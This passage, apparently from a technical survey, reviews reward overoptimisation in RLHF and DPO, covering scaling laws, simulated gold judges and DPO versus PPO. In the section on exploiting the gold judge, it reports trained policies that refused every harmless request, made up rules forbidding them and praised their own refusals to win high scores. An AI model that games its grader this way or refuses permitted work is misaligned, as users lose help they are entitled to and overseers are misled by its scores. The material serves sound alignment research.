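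Yang and colleagues go further in their main theorem and claim that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if the condition holds, which is too strong. To prove that the objectives differ when the condition fails, they show that slightly raising the log-odds of the preferred response lowers the DPO loss. But the calculation assumes that every label on a pair favours the same response, and with such labels the loss would fall in the same way if the condition held. The cause is again unanimous data, not the reference model. If some people choose the other response, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the DPO loss has a minimum at the RLHF solution whether or not the condition holds. Yang and colleagues concede that the algebraic step in DPO's derivation is valid in either case. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the two methods share an optimal policy whenever the Bradley-Terry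 loss has a minimiser, even if real preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model.

The condition determines whether the shared solution ranks the preferred response first. Both methods optimise improvement over the reference model, so if that model favours the wrong response, even a large improvement may leave that response ahead.

Yang and colleagues also deliberately corrupted reference models to three degrees, then trained from each on clean preference data, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. DPO reached length-controlled win rates of 17%, 15% and 16% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. A variant with an added margin, which they designed for this problem, reached 28%, 27% and 24%. The gap suggests that a poor reference model hurts DPO in practice. The experiment included no RLHF run, so it does not test the claim about equivalence.

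### Why lower beta does not always mean more drift

All the arguments so far treat a lower beta as permission to move further from the reference model. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that in an actual training run the relation can reverse. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to Δ has size

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta),$$

so beta has two roles. Inside the sigmoid it determines how large Δ must become before the gradient fades. In front, it scales every update, including the first, where the gradient is β/2. A very small beta therefore allows a large shift but makes the steps towards it tiny.

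Kruzhilov assumes that training effectively stops once this gradient falls below some tolerance τ, which stands for noise, the decay of the learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting the gradient equal to τ and solving gives

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right) \quad \text{for } \beta > 2\tau.$$

For beta below 2τ, the gradient is too small from the start, so the policy hardly moves. Above that, the achieved shift rises to a peak at a beta of about 4.6τ and then declines. With τ at 0.0006, close to the value Kruzhilov estimated, the formula gives a shift of zero at beta 0.0012, about 460 nats at 0.0028, 275 at 0.01 and 51 at 0.1.

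The measurements match the predicted pattern. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the HelpSteer3 preference data, using plain gradient descent and a fixed learning-rate setting. KL divergence reached 0.54 nats per token at beta 0.01 and 0.83 at beta 0.002, but at even smaller values of beta the policy stayed close to the reference model. The size of the first gradient was proportional to beta to within about 2% over a twentyfold range.

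None of this changes the optimum of the DPO loss. A higher learning rate can compensate for a small beta. AdamW, an optimiser that rescales its own steps, hides part of the effect, though Kruzhilov still saw it with AdamW at very small betas. In this setup, drift peaked at a beta near 0.003, so lowering beta from 0.1 towards that value increases drift, as the usual account predicts.

The same entanglement makes loss curves misleading. The DPO loss depends only on the product βΔ, so a run with half the beta and twice the shift has the same loss. Kruzhilov found two such runs on another dataset, UltraFeedback. One used a beta of 0.01, and the other used a beta of 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by about 14 percentage points. Anyone who compares DPO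 runs at different strengths therefore needs to measure KL divergence directly.

### From the proofs to real models

Most of these results assume that each response's probability can vary independently. But a neural network computes all the probabilities from shared parameters, so training on one pair also changes the probabilities of similar responses. This may rule out some of the bad solutions that the DPO loss permits and make others more likely. Counting unknowns and equations shows only that many solutions exist. Later theories of falling likelihoods are based instead on how the network represents each response.

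The theorems about tails concern limits that no training run reaches. A model with a finite context window can write only finitely many texts, so its reward has a maximum and is never strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if its scores get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well. Whether this is true of the responses a policy will find during training is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between reward models.

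The proofs also assume that the labels reflect the true reward, apart from noise. Gao and colleagues point out that labels can fail to match what people intended. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand learned to look as though it was grasping a ball, because that was enough to convince the people watching. A policy can get a perfect score on the "true" reward in a theorem and still fail in this way.

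Developers cannot predict from the mathematics alone where true reward will begin to fall. In the three-response example, true reward peaks at a beta of 0.82. If the reference model gave the wrong answer 2% of the time instead of 1%, and the ordinary answer correspondingly less often, the peak would move to 1.57. Developers would need to know how often such wrong answers occur and how badly the reward model misjudges them. Nobody knows this in advance for a real model, so the peak can be found only by experiment.

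## Optimising against a reward model with a simulated judge

Researchers have to measure true reward at many strengths of optimisation to find where it peaks and to fit a formula to the curve. This is very expensive with human judges, because neighbouring points on the curve differ only slightly in quality, so each point takes a large number of comparisons. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a reward model in place of the humans. Many later experiments on overoptimisation use the same design.

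### The design

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. A language model generated pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the response that the gold model scored higher counted as preferred. The researchers collected 100,000 of these comparisons, set aside a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They excluded two even smaller proxies because these did hardly better than chance. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO without a KL penalty or best-of-*n*, and scored the responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

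Each proxy learns from a limited sample of the gold model's choices, as an ordinary reward model does from people's choices. But the gold model can also easily score any number of further responses, so the researchers could trace the whole curve. They shifted all the scores so that the starting policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

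### Two fitted curves

In nearly every run, gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. Gao and colleagues found that the curves had a simple form when they plotted them against the square root of the KL divergence, *d*. The gain in gold reward was

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

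Each method has its own *a*, which sets how quickly gold reward rises, and its own *b*, which sets how strongly the proxy's errors lower it. The researchers chose these formulas by trying several on their data, not by deriving them from a theory.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) partly explain the square root in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. They reweight responses by exp(*t* × proxy reward) with a very small *t*. Average gold reward then rises by about *t* times the covariance of the two rewards, while the KL divergence is about *t*²/2 times the variance of the proxy reward. The gain is therefore proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. If gold reward has a standard deviation of 1, the coefficient is √2 times the correlation between proxy and gold reward, so a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to an *a* of about 1.

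The next term in their expansion is proportional to the KL divergence, so the formula has the same form as the best-of-*n* law. The coefficient of that term can have either sign, however, so the curve need not bend downwards. Choi and colleagues tested the formula against human ratings, but only up to 0.10 nats, a hundredth of the range that Gao and colleagues covered with best-of-*n*.

Gao and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning law cannot be right near *d* = 0, because its slope there is infinite. Replacing log *d* with log(1 + *d*) removes the problem, but that version was substantially worse at predicting the rest of the curve.

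The laws make it possible to calculate where optimisation should stop. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), where its height is *a*²/(4*b*). For reinforcement learning, the slope of the curve is

$$\frac{dR_{\text{RL}}}{dd} = a - b\log d - b.$$

At the peak this is zero, so log *d* = *a*/*b* − 1, and

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\,a/b-1}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = b\,d_{\text{peak}}.$$

The height follows because *a* − *b* log *d* equals *b* at the peak. With made-up coefficients of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, the exponent is 1.5, so the peak is at *d* = 4.48 (a KL divergence of about 20 nats) and its height is 1.79 standard deviations. Gold reward returns to its starting level at 148 nats. The next table keeps *a* at 1 and varies *b*.

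| *b* | *d* at the peak | KL divergence at the peak (nats) | Gain at the peak | KL divergence at which the gain is gone (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 55 |
| 0.4 | 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 | 148 |
| 0.3 | 10.3 | 106 | 3.09 | 786 |

A small error in the fitted coefficient *b* can put the predicted peak far from the real one. But the curve is quite flat near the top. If *u* is the distance *d* as a fraction of its value at the peak, the law gives a gain of *u*(1 − log *u*) times the maximum, whatever the coefficients. A run that stops at half the peak's KL divergence gets 95% of the maximum gain, and one that goes to twice the peak's KL divergence gets 92%.

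Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* law when they had data only up to *n* = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to *n* = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the law predicted the new results accurately. The extrapolation was fairly short, since sixty times as many samples increase *d* only from 2.4 to 3.2. The test of the reinforcement learning law was easier. The researchers fitted the law to the early part of each curve and compared it with the rest, but they had already seen whole curves when they chose the formula.

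They had less success fitting the proxy reward, the only one of the two that a developer normally sees during training. It grew roughly in proportion to *d*, but a straight line did not fit well enough, and their other fits were too low at high KL divergence.

### What changed the curve

Larger reward models gave higher and later peaks. For best-of-*n*, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of *a* fitted every size, and only *b* fell as the reward model grew. This suggests that in reinforcement learning a larger reward model delays the decline but hardly affects how fast the policy improves at first.

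More preference data also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave no better gold reward than one pass, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons did much better. Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of data. They warn that the threshold may be specific to their set-up, because larger reward models did not need substantially less data to reach it than small ones, which contradicted other internal OpenAI results.

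The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same, so the larger policy was no quicker to exploit the proxy's errors. This comparison covers only two policy sizes.

The KL penalty was a weak safeguard, at least with these training settings. Gao and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-parameter policies against a reward model of the same size, using several penalty strengths. A penalty made the run settle at some KL divergence instead of drifting further. At any given KL divergence, however, the penalised policy had a higher proxy reward than an unpenalised one but no measurable advantage in gold reward.

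PPO's own limit on the size of each update also slowed the drift, and it seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, though the researchers could not explain why.

### Why KL divergence cannot compare methods

Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-*n* both to improve gold reward and to make it decline. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert puts the difference at about tenfold. This difference does not show that ten nats of PPO are safer than ten nats of best-of-*n*.

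Best-of-*n* only chooses among responses written by the reference model, whereas each PPO step starts from the policy the previous step produced, so changes build up whether or not they affect the reward. If the reference model opens its answers in twenty equally common ways and training happens to settle on one, the KL divergence grows by about 3 nats, but the answers get neither better nor worse. A KL divergence of 10 nats can therefore reflect a lot of useful selection or very little.

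Choi and colleagues found a similar loss in a small DPO experiment with a reward model as judge. The policy gained about half as much as ideal reweighting would have at the same KL divergence.

When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, PPO and best-of-*n* looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward then peaked higher.

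### What a simulated judge cannot show

The gold model is itself a flawed reward model, as one of the paper's examples shows. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, best-of-*n* chose "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With a hundred, it chose an answer about a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. With 30,000, it chose an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The paper's smooth curves are averages over many such prompts.

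Errors that the gold model shares with the proxies are a more serious problem, because they never appear as a gap between the two scores. All the reward models had the same architecture, and the proxies learned from the gold model's choices. Gao and colleagues mention the resulting correlation between the gold and proxy models as a reason the results might not carry over to human judges. The gold model was also perfectly consistent, whereas InstructGPT's labellers agreed on only about 73% of comparisons. Both differences suggest that the experiment understates how quickly a reward model trained on human choices would fail, but its curves don't show by how much.

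Anthropic tried a variation that removes one of these weaknesses. According to Lambert, the company split its human preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, then optimised a policy against one model and scored it with both. The second model does not supply the first one's labels, but if labellers throughout the dataset prefer confident answers, both models learn to score those answers higher.

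No version of this design can detect a mismatch between people's choices and what they want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

### Other judges at inference time

Later experiments with best-of-*n* have often found the same rise and fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) provides the most independent check by applying best-of-*n* to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with an answer key. With standard reward models, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples increased. The answer key shares no errors with the reward model, so the decline cannot be an artefact of using one model to judge another. However, accuracy on these problems is only one narrow kind of quality.

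Other results come from newer families of reward models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three kinds of reward model at up to 405 samples, or 5 nats. The responses chosen by the standard kind had the highest proxy scores and the lowest gold scores of the three. In *APLOT* (2025), which proposes another way to train reward models, optimising against an 8-billion-parameter proxy kept raising the score from a 27-billion-parameter gold model up to 5 nats. That is weak evidence against an eventual decline, because better reward models should peak later and 5 nats is only half the range in the original experiment.

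*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) argues that under best-of-*n*, expected gold reward can change direction at most once as *n* grows, so it always rises, always falls, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. The paper states this for any bounded, non-negative gold reward, which is too general. Suppose gold reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for the rest. Expected gold reward then rises from 0.40 for a single sample to 0.61 for best-of-3, falls to 0.05 for best-of-45 and rises to 0.99 for best-of-5,000. The claim does hold if gold reward changes direction at most once as proxy score increases.

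Khalaf and colleagues ran an experiment modelled on the original. They trained proxies with only 44 million parameters on between 10,000 and 80,000 preference pairs, and drew 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, gold reward peaked and then declined. They also consider the case where a proxy is so poor that selecting by it lowers gold reward from the start, which makes the reference model the best policy. The law Gao and colleagues fitted describes reward models that help at first, and a developer cannot assume that every reward model will.

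### More data and larger judges

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives a formula for the effect of data, which the original results lacked. The gold model has 70 billion parameters, the proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion, and the number of comparisons, *M*, ranges from 600 to 300,000. The paper first argues from theory that if gold reward is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy that moves *K* nats from the reference model can gain at most σ√(2*K*). But *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, and the best of that many random draws is about σ√(2 log 2*M*) above average. The smaller limit applies, so moving further than about log 2*M* nats does not raise the possible gain.

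The measurements fit this prediction well. With a 0.6-billion-parameter proxy and up to 8,192 samples per prompt, a formula based on √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80% for one based on √*M*. A formula based on log *M* explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but both logarithmic formulas imply strongly diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log *M*) by only 40%.

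This theory explains why gold reward might plateau, but not why it would decline. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each response's gold reward given the comparisons. Expected gold reward then equals expected proxy reward, so optimising the proxy harder never lowers either. The declines in real experiments must come from reward models that fall short of this ideal, for example by giving confident but wrong scores to responses unlike those in their training data.

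### Accuracy does not predict the peak

Developers would like to know how well a reward model will withstand optimisation before they train a policy against it. Gao and colleagues suggested that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons might be equally robust, regardless of their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this. Later experiments provide evidence against using accuracy to predict robustness.

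Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested language-model judges that give their verdicts in words. The gold judge has 32 billion parameters. It was trained on votes on Reddit stories and agreed with 79% of held-out vote outcomes. The gold judge labelled stories to train proxy judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, some of which answered immediately while others wrote out their reasoning first. The policy learned by online DPO, in which it keeps writing new pairs of stories and the proxy judge picks the better one.

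On a fixed set of stories, the reasoning judges were more accurate than same-sized judges that answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately produced the better policy at its peak. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's rating from the gold judge rose to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would beat the final one about 85% of the time. By the end of training, a policy trained with a version of the same judge that had not been fine-tuned had overtaken it, with a rating of 542.

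The familiar rise and fall can thus occur with a newer kind of judge and with DPO updates. The comparison between the two kinds of judge is less certain, because they also differed in how they were trained. The gold judge also answered immediately, which may have favoured proxies of the same kind. A smaller follow-up by Raychev and colleagues with another judge was inconclusive.

One reason for the mismatch is that accuracy on random pairs is a poor measure of accuracy on the responses that optimisation selects. Suppose a reward model ranks all responses correctly, except that it places the worst 1% above everything else. It gets 98% of random pairs right, but best-of-100 picks a bad response 63% of the time, and best-of-1,000 almost always does. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by analysing different patterns of error. When the proxy is wrong about its highest-scoring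 responses, performance can look acceptable at low KL divergence and then collapse as the divergence grows. If the proxy ranks the best responses accurately, errors lower down matter much less.

### When the policy exploits the gold judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the most worrying re-test. Its gold judge is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before scoring each response from 0 to 9. The proxy judges have 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The paper uses reinforcement learning to train three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps.

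With proxies that gave a score immediately, the gold judge's scores again rose and then fell, while most policies eventually earned the proxy's top score of 9. Larger proxies delayed the fall and raised the peak, as in 2022, but even the 14-billion-parameter proxy did not prevent the fall, and neither did a KL penalty.

With proxies trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. But when Liu and colleagues inspected 100 answers from the policy based on Llama 3.1, every one refused a harmless request, made up a rule that supposedly forbade it, and added text praising the refusal. On a graph of the gold score, this failure looks like a solution to overoptimisation. The gold judge still gave high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to guard against the trick.

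The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that played no part in the training. When GPT-4.1 compared answers on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, the same policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The other two policies did worse there.

The proxies' accuracy did not predict this. A 4-billion-parameter judge trained on the gold judge's reasoning and an 8-billion-parameter judge trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone had almost the same agreement with the gold judge, at 85.9 and 86.0 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Policies trained with the 8-billion-parameter judge showed the usual decline in gold score, but those trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge did not. A likely explanation is that a proxy trained on the gold judge's reasoning also learns its weaknesses, so outputs that exploit the proxy also score well with the gold judge.

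Gao and colleagues had warned that their laws might not hold under manipulation of this kind, and the policy that did it here had only 8 billion parameters. In any experiment with a simulated judge, therefore, a falling gold score is good evidence that optimisation has gone too far, but a rising score can mean either that the answers are improving or that the policy has found a weakness in the gold judge. In this case, the researchers could tell the difference only by reading what the policy wrote.

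## DPO at different strengths of optimisation

The policies in those experiments learned from a separate reward model or judge. Basic DPO uses neither, so there is no proxy score to plot against true quality. Researchers can still vary beta and the number of training steps, measure how far the policy moves from the reference model, and have the policy's answers judged. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) did this for DPO and the related losses IPO and SLiC.

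### Win rates that rise and fall

The researchers used open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on summaries of Reddit posts, then trained it with each of the three losses at seven values of beta, for a total of 63 combinations. Each run made one pass over about 92,000 pairs of summaries, and the researchers saved several checkpoints per run. GPT-4 compared the policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with human-written ones. Unlike the gold models in most simulated experiments, GPT-4 had not labelled the training data, so the policies could not have learned its errors from the labels.

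With all three losses, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. When beta was low, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best about a quarter of the way through the pass, then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. That is about 180 updates into training, only 30 after the learning rate reached its full value. The policy had not yet seen any pair twice, so memorising repeated examples cannot explain the decline.

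The smallest model did worst. At the same beta, it drifted much further from the reference model than the larger ones did, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. In the RLHF experiments of Gao and colleagues, policy size hardly affected where gold reward peaked, but a larger reward model delayed the peak. In DPO, a single network serves as both policy and reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

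At the same beta, IPO drifted less from the reference model than DPO and SLiC and was less prone to decline. With 6.9 billion parameters, it showed little or no overoptimisation. One would expect this from a loss that targets a fixed shift in the log-odds instead of an unlimited one. However, the same beta does not constrain drift equally strongly in different losses, so IPO may have declined less partly because its models stayed closer to the reference model.

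With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a small difference between two checkpoints means little. The evidence is that the same shape appears across dozens of runs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues saw similar trends for DPO and SLiC with another model, Gemma 2 2B, on Anthropic's dialogue data.

Later work found the same pattern. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on Reddit summaries and judged its output with a gold reward model. At a beta of 0.01, the performance of DPO and most of the existing variants they tried peaked after 30 to 40% of the data and then declined. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this rise and fall as common among direct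 alignment algorithms.

### How well the reinforcement-learning law fits

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues fitted the law *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), which Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning, using GPT-4's win rate in place of gold reward. Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence. The law's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in *d*, the form of the best-of-*n* law, fitted about as well. The results are therefore evidence for using the square root of KL divergence, but not for choosing one of these two laws over the other.

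The choice of curve matters when extrapolating beyond the peak. At twice the *d* of the peak, the quadratic predicts that none of the peak gain remains, while the reinforcement-learning law predicts that 61% of it does. The researchers fitted their curves to finished runs, which is an easier test than predicting the later part of a run from the earlier part.

### Why the loss does not show when to stop

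Developers normally monitor a DPO run by its loss and the accuracy of its implicit reward, which is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. Neither was a useful guide to the win rate. Accuracy had little or no correlation with the win rate for DPO and SLiC. It had a weak positive correlation for IPO, but only because larger models both fitted the data better and wrote better summaries. Among IPO models of the same size, there was no visible relationship.

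Both numbers measure how the policy ranks recorded responses, whereas the win rate depends on the responses the policy generates. The policy can move probability to other responses without changing either number.

Stopping when the validation loss stops improving, the usual guard against overfitting, is therefore unreliable here. A developer has to generate answers from several checkpoints and have them compared by people or by a judge that did not supply the training labels. If each checkpoint answers different prompts, telling a win rate of 60% from one of 57% takes roughly 2,000 answers per checkpoint. Saving checkpoints before the end of the first pass also helps, because the best policy may appear before then.

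### Why DPO can fail without a reward model

In RLHF, an error in the reward model affects the policy only once the policy generates a response that the reward model scores too highly. Further training then makes such responses more common. In DPO, an error in the implicit reward can affect the policy without the policy first generating such a response, because the policy's own probabilities determine that reward.

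*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that a DPO policy is the exact RLHF optimum for its own implicit reward. If training on other responses happens to make an unseen response ten times as likely, that response's implicit reward rises by 0.23 when beta is 0.1. An error in the implicit reward for an unseen response therefore immediately affects how often the policy writes it, and developers have no separate reward model to test first.

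*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared how DPO and PPO fail in a small artificial problem with eight prompts and eight responses. The preference pairs covered only some of the responses. Both the reward model and DPO overrated some of the responses missing from the pairs, and DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO used the flawed reward model but kept such responses rare, because its KL penalty applies to every response the policy generates.

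DPO has some restraint of its own, but it weakens as the policy moves. Nguyen and colleagues show this by expanding the loss for a small shift Δ in the log-odds of a pair. For DPO this gives

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta\Delta}{2} + \frac{\beta^2\Delta^2}{8}.$$

The middle term pushes the two responses apart, and the last one penalises large shifts. If both responses are fresh samples from the policy, the last term's gradient points in the same direction as that of the KL divergence, so the term acts as a KL penalty. If the responses come from a fixed dataset, the term limits only how those recorded responses move relative to each other. In an example with four possible responses, Nguyen and colleagues found that the gradients of this term and the KL divergence pointed in nearly the same direction when beta was high but could point in opposing directions when it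 was very low.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues suggest another mechanism, which works through individual tokens. A language model writes one token at a time, so the value of an unfinished response depends on how it might continue. In their analysis this value is

$$V = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\text{value of the continuation}}{\beta}\right),$$

where the average is over continuations from the reference model. Suppose that 99% of continuations are worth 0, and that the model wrongly values the other 1%, which never occur in the data, at 1. With beta at 1, the unfinished response is worth 0.02. With beta at 0.1, it is worth 0.54, so one rare mistake makes everything leading up to it look attractive. This could explain why a policy that ranks recorded pairs well still writes poor answers, but the paper offers it as an interpretation and does not test it.

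### A tree with 27 sequences

A real language model has too many possible responses for anyone to list them all and see how the probability has shifted among them. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues avoided this problem in the recurrent-network experiment mentioned earlier. Each sequence consists of three successive choices among three actions, so only 27 exist. The network first learned to imitate three of them, and the single preference compared two of those three. They applied each loss at betas of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

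The probability that moved to unseen sequences tended to collect on only a few of them, and the trend was similar at every beta. In one DPO run, the preferred sequence seemed to keep much of its probability, but three repetitions gave noisy and widely differing results.

The experiment had no contradictory labels, reward model or judge, so the loss and the way the network generalises are enough to produce the effect. The researchers deliberately exaggerated the problem by using a single pair, an extreme case of scarce data. The tree has no true reward, so the experiment shows that probability moves to unseen sequences but not that those sequences are worse.

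### DPO against PPO

Xu and colleagues then compared DPO and PPO on real tasks, using models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. On general dialogue, GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better in 42% of comparisons, DPO's better in 30%, and the rest as ties. The gap was far wider on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Each model generated 1,000 programs per problem and could submit ten of them. The fine-tuned starting model solved 15.2% of the test problems and PPO raised this to 22.4%, but the DPO model solved none and produced a lot of meaningless code.

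The programming result is weak evidence of how PPO copes with a flawed reward model, because its reward came from running the programs on test cases. The training data also differed, since DPO learned from programs in the dataset and PPO learned from programs its own policy had written. But that difference does not explain the whole gap, because an iterative form of DPO, which alternates between generating new responses and training on them, solved only 3.2%.

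On a safety dataset, DPO's results depended heavily on the training data. Starting from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, DPO produced safe answers 55% of the time. Fine-tuning the starting model on the dataset's safe answers raised this to 72%, and removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe as well raised it to 96%. Four rounds of iterative DPO reached 99.9%, about the same as PPO, although PPO's answers scored much higher for helpfulness.

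PPO's results depended just as heavily on its settings. On introductory problems from APPS, another programming benchmark, a basic version of PPO cut the 34-billion-parameter model's pass rate from 39% to 18%. When Xu and colleagues rescaled the training signal, used larger batches and slowly updated the reference model towards the policy, the pass rate rose to 44%.

DPO does better in other comparisons. Raheja and Pochhi cite 2024 work by Ivison and colleagues in which DPO could match PPO when the preference data were good. Better data brought an 8% improvement, while switching from DPO to PPO brought 2.5%. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), DPO beat PPO because PPO severely overoptimised its reward model.

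Reviews since then mostly describe a trade-off. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) says that DPO tends to train more stably than PPO but handles wrong labels less well. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) cites evidence that DPO is more sensitive to data quality and to a mismatch between the data and the model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still uses the dialogue result from Xu and colleagues as evidence that DPO can do worse, and suggests running DPO online, on pairs that the policy generates during training.

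These findings are compatible. PPO can fail because of its reward model or its many settings, while DPO depends more on whether the preference pairs in its training data resemble the policy's own outputs.

### Fixed pairs against fresh pairs

Comparing DPO with PPO changes both the loss and the source of the data. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) changed only the data. It trained policies with the IPO loss, either offline, on a fixed set of pairs, or online, on pairs that the policy generated during training. A proxy preference model labelled the online pairs. This model was trained on the same fixed set, so online training had no extra information about preferences. Most policies had 770 million parameters. A gold model with 11 billion parameters labelled the fixed set and evaluated the results.

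Online training did not prevent overoptimisation. On all four datasets, win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, for both online and offline training. But online policies generally had higher win rates at the same KL divergence, and their peak win rates were higher on every dataset. If anything, the comparison favoured offline training, because the researchers tried many settings for it and only one for online training.

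They then tested several explanations:

- **More varied data.** They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. On three of the four datasets this brought little improvement, although the new policy saw exactly the same pairs.
- **Better answers.** They trained offline on pairs written by a finished online policy, whose answers were far better than the originals. The result was only slightly better than the starting model.
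- **The loss function.** They replaced IPO with plain imitation of the preferred responses, and a gap remained on most of the datasets.
- **Model size.** They enlarged the policy to 11 billion parameters, which narrowed the gap slowly but did not close it.

Taking at least one response in each pair from the starting model did help. Pairs seem to be most useful when they are close to the policy's current outputs, which would also explain why shuffling the online data made it ineffective.

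Theory gives a reason for this. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in an idealised setting, a DPO step makes a response more likely if it wins more often than the policy's implicit rewards predict, and less likely if it wins less often. If a response appears in no pair, the data can't correct a mistaken implicit reward for it. When new pairs are sampled from the current policy, a bad response that the policy has started to favour soon appears in the data and loses. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) likewise argues that online training can expose ranking errors that fixed pairs hide.

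The same experiments give another reason to distrust ranking accuracy. Offline policies ranked 60 to 70% of the recorded pairs correctly and online policies ranked about half or fewer correctly, but the online policies produced better answers.

Fresh pairs help less when their labels are less accurate. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the proxy model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the original data, which may partly explain why online training eventually failed too. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) warns that online DPO may do poorly when a weaker model supplies the labels, unless that model keeps learning from the policy's new responses.

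### Comparisons with newer models

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, mostly measuring accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 58% with online reinforcement learning, 54% with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 49% with DPO. None of 19 alternatives to the DPO loss, including IPO, was significantly better than DPO.

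That does not prove the losses are equal. One alternative scored four points above DPO but missed the threshold, which Li had made strict to account for the many comparisons. Li also ran each method only at its default settings, not at several strengths, so the result does not contradict the finding that IPO declines less under optimisation pressure. However, the study gives good reason to be wary of rankings from small models. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, came last of the five offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion. Li had no online reinforcement-learning runs at the larger size.

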